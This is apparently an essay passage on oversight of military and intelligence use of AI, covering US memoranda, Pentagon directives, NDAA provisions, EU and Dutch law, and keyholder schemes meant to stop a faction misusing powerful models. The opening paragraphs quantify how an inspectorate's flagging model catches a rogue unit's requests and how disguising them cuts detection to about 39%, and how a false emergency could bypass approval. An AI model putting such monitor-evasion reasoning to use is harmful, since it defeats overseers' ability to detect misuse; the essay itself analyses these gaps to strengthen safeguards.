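If each of the unit's 12 people makes 200 AI requests a day, the unit makes 72,000 in 30 days. One reviewer reading a request a minute would need 150 eight-hour days to read them all, so the inspectorate uses its own model to pick out suspicious requests. If that model mistakenly flags 1% of ordinary requests, a reviewer has about 720 to examine, which takes 60 hours at five minutes each.

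Suppose 50 of the requests serve the commander's hidden purpose, and the inspectorate's model has an independent 10% chance of flagging each. The chance that it flags at least one would be 99%. If the unit disguised these requests so well that they looked no more suspicious than ordinary ones, that chance would fall to about 39%, and the reviewer would still have to recognise a flagged request among hundreds of false alarms.

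A commander's best opportunity may be to claim a false emergency, because any workable system would let a unit start at once when lives are at risk and obtain approval afterwards. To limit the damage, an emergency should postpone only the approval. Logging and limits on targets should stay in force, and the keyholders should review the claim within a day. These safeguards would not stop a commander who persuaded three keyholders, but each person approached might report the plot.

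### American law

The United States has parts of such a system, spread across presidential policy, a Pentagon directive and the annual defence acts. In October 2024 President Joe Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, with a framework for how agencies should use the technology. The framework prohibited some uses, including removing a human from decisions to use nuclear weapons, and required agencies to keep an inventory of their high-impact uses. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the privacy group EPIC describes the framework as a set of concrete steps for protecting rights and liberties, and thinks its replacement gives agencies little guidance on how to protect them.

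President Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires agencies to obtain the most advanced models from several suppliers and to ensure that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system without the government's approval. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies. The memorandum also prohibits unlawful or unauthorised surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that staff respect civil liberties and privacy.

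The requirement to use several suppliers could help against a faction, although the White House's stated aim was to end dependence on single companies. The accountability rules would help much less. They rely on the same chain of command that a rogue general or agency head would belong to, and the published text does not require anyone outside that chain to hold records of how staff use AI. The memorandum ordered a classified annex and a more detailed AI governance policy, both due in early September, which may fill some of these gaps.

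In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, says the memorandum leaves open who decides which uses are lawful, and he thinks Congress should decide. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks in the same piece that the memorandum keeps more of Biden's policy than the White House admits. But he writes that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect the other branches of government, and he doubts that the White House has earned trust on that point.

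The Pentagon already requires something like joint approval for autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before its use in operations. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. Since the defence act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon has had to report each waiver, with reasons, within 30 days to Congress, which is outside the chain of command. However, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon does not have to tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than expected.

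The same act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027, and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A major system is one that at least 500 people in the department use each year. That definition would cover GenAI.mil, but not a model used only by the 12 people in the invented cyber unit. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users, which would make access to them exclusive. The law doesn't make clear whether anyone must assess such systems to the same standard.

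Congress is considering stricter rules in the defence bill for fiscal 2027. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' versions as attempts to restrain the Pentagon's power over policy. According to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, the House had passed its version by mid-October 2026, but the Senate's had passed only in committee. The two chambers must agree on a single text before the bill can become law.

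| Version | Main rules relevant to unauthorised use |
|---|---|
| House | The Pentagon must update its policy on autonomous weapons within a year and have procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force involving AI. The policy would also cover AI that helps plan operations or choose targets. |
| Senate committee | Operators must be able to supervise autonomous systems, intervene and take manual control. The systems must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon must record failures and near misses, and may not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. |

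The House's rule on identifying who authorises force comes closest to providing what an investigator would need after an unauthorised operation. Its rule on planning is also important, since a misleading plan can commit a government to an operation before any weapon is fired. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that ordinary planning teams have built-in checks because they include many people with different expertise. An AI system may consider the same factors, but he thinks it is almost impossible to understand how it reaches a decision.

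The Senate committee's records would also help investigators if someone outside the unit could read them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than some Democratic senators' bills. The committee also wants the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation to check that autonomous systems work reliably in realistic conditions, but the same year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

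### The European exemption and a Dutch veto

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers private suppliers as well as public bodies. The Act can apply if someone uses the same system for another purpose, such as ordinary police work. Limits on how armies and intelligence services in the EU use AI therefore come mainly from national law.

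National law can give people outside the chain of command a veto over the use of technical tools. In the Netherlands, a three-member board called the TIB reviews the minister's permission before the intelligence services hack a device or use certain other intrusive powers. Most of its members must have experience as judges, and it has also had a technical expert. If the board finds the permission unlawful, the permission lapses and the service may not go ahead.

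A second body, the CTIVD, oversees the services while they work. Since 2024, a temporary law on countries with offensive cyber programmes has moved some checks from the TIB to the CTIVD so that the services can act faster. The CTIVD can order a service to stop an operation and delete data. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, resigned in 2022 because he thought the proposed law weakened the checks made in advance.

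Both bodies rely heavily on what the services tell them, as the American surveillance court did with the NSA's phone records. They also oversee only the two intelligence services, and the army data centre that monitored Dutch citizens during the pandemic belonged to neither. Rules for powerful AI would need to apply to the model whichever organisation uses it, or a faction could move the work to a unit that no oversight body covers.

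### Speed, open models and the people with the keys

The military is likely to object mainly that such controls cause delay. If an army has to wait for three signatures while an enemy attacks its networks, it may lose those networks. The White House has blamed earlier rules for slowing the adoption of AI. Retired Air Force general Bill Bender supports oversight by Congress but worries that officials will not loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

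Governments can avoid much of the delay by using different kinds of control for different tasks. They could delegate the defence of military networks to officers, under conditions agreed in advance, and keep assertive control over unrestricted models and any operation on domestic networks, since a country rarely has an urgent need to attack the computers of its own institutions. The hardest cases are surprise operations abroad, where delay can do real harm but an unauthorised attack could start a war.

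Open-weight models are a more serious problem, because a unit can run one without permission from a supplier or keyholder. NSPM-11 encourages agencies to adapt open-source AI and to develop their own when commercial products are unsuitable. A government can still control its own computers and data, keep a list of every model running on them, and make it an offence to run one in secret. But a small group with a few good machines could escape notice. Access controls therefore offer less protection as freely available models get closer in capability to the restricted ones.

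A leader may also abolish the rules. Biden's framework lasted less than two years before his successor replaced it on his own authority, whereas repealing an act of Congress takes another act. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards while seizing power. It argues that one person could not remove some of them, such as technical limits enforced by a supplier, and that leaders may never consider a coup if they see no clear opportunity. The first argument is weaker for military AI in the United States, because NSPM-11 directs agencies to make sure that suppliers cannot disable a system or stop the government from using it.

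Controls on access can make a takeover easier if the wrong people hold the keys. A permissive action link, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, does not restrain a president who can release the code. Similarly, a rule that only the head of government may unlock the strongest models would not restrain the head of government. Giving the keys to people chosen by one leader would be little better, and a group that kept its keys for decades could use them to block lawful decisions by elected governments.

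To reduce this risk, the legislature and the courts could choose some of the keyholders, for staggered fixed terms. No group of keyholders should be able to extend its own powers. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to review them. Access controls for AI could also require regular renewal. If the legislature failed to agree on new rules in time, permission to use unrestricted models should lapse, but the duty to keep records should continue.
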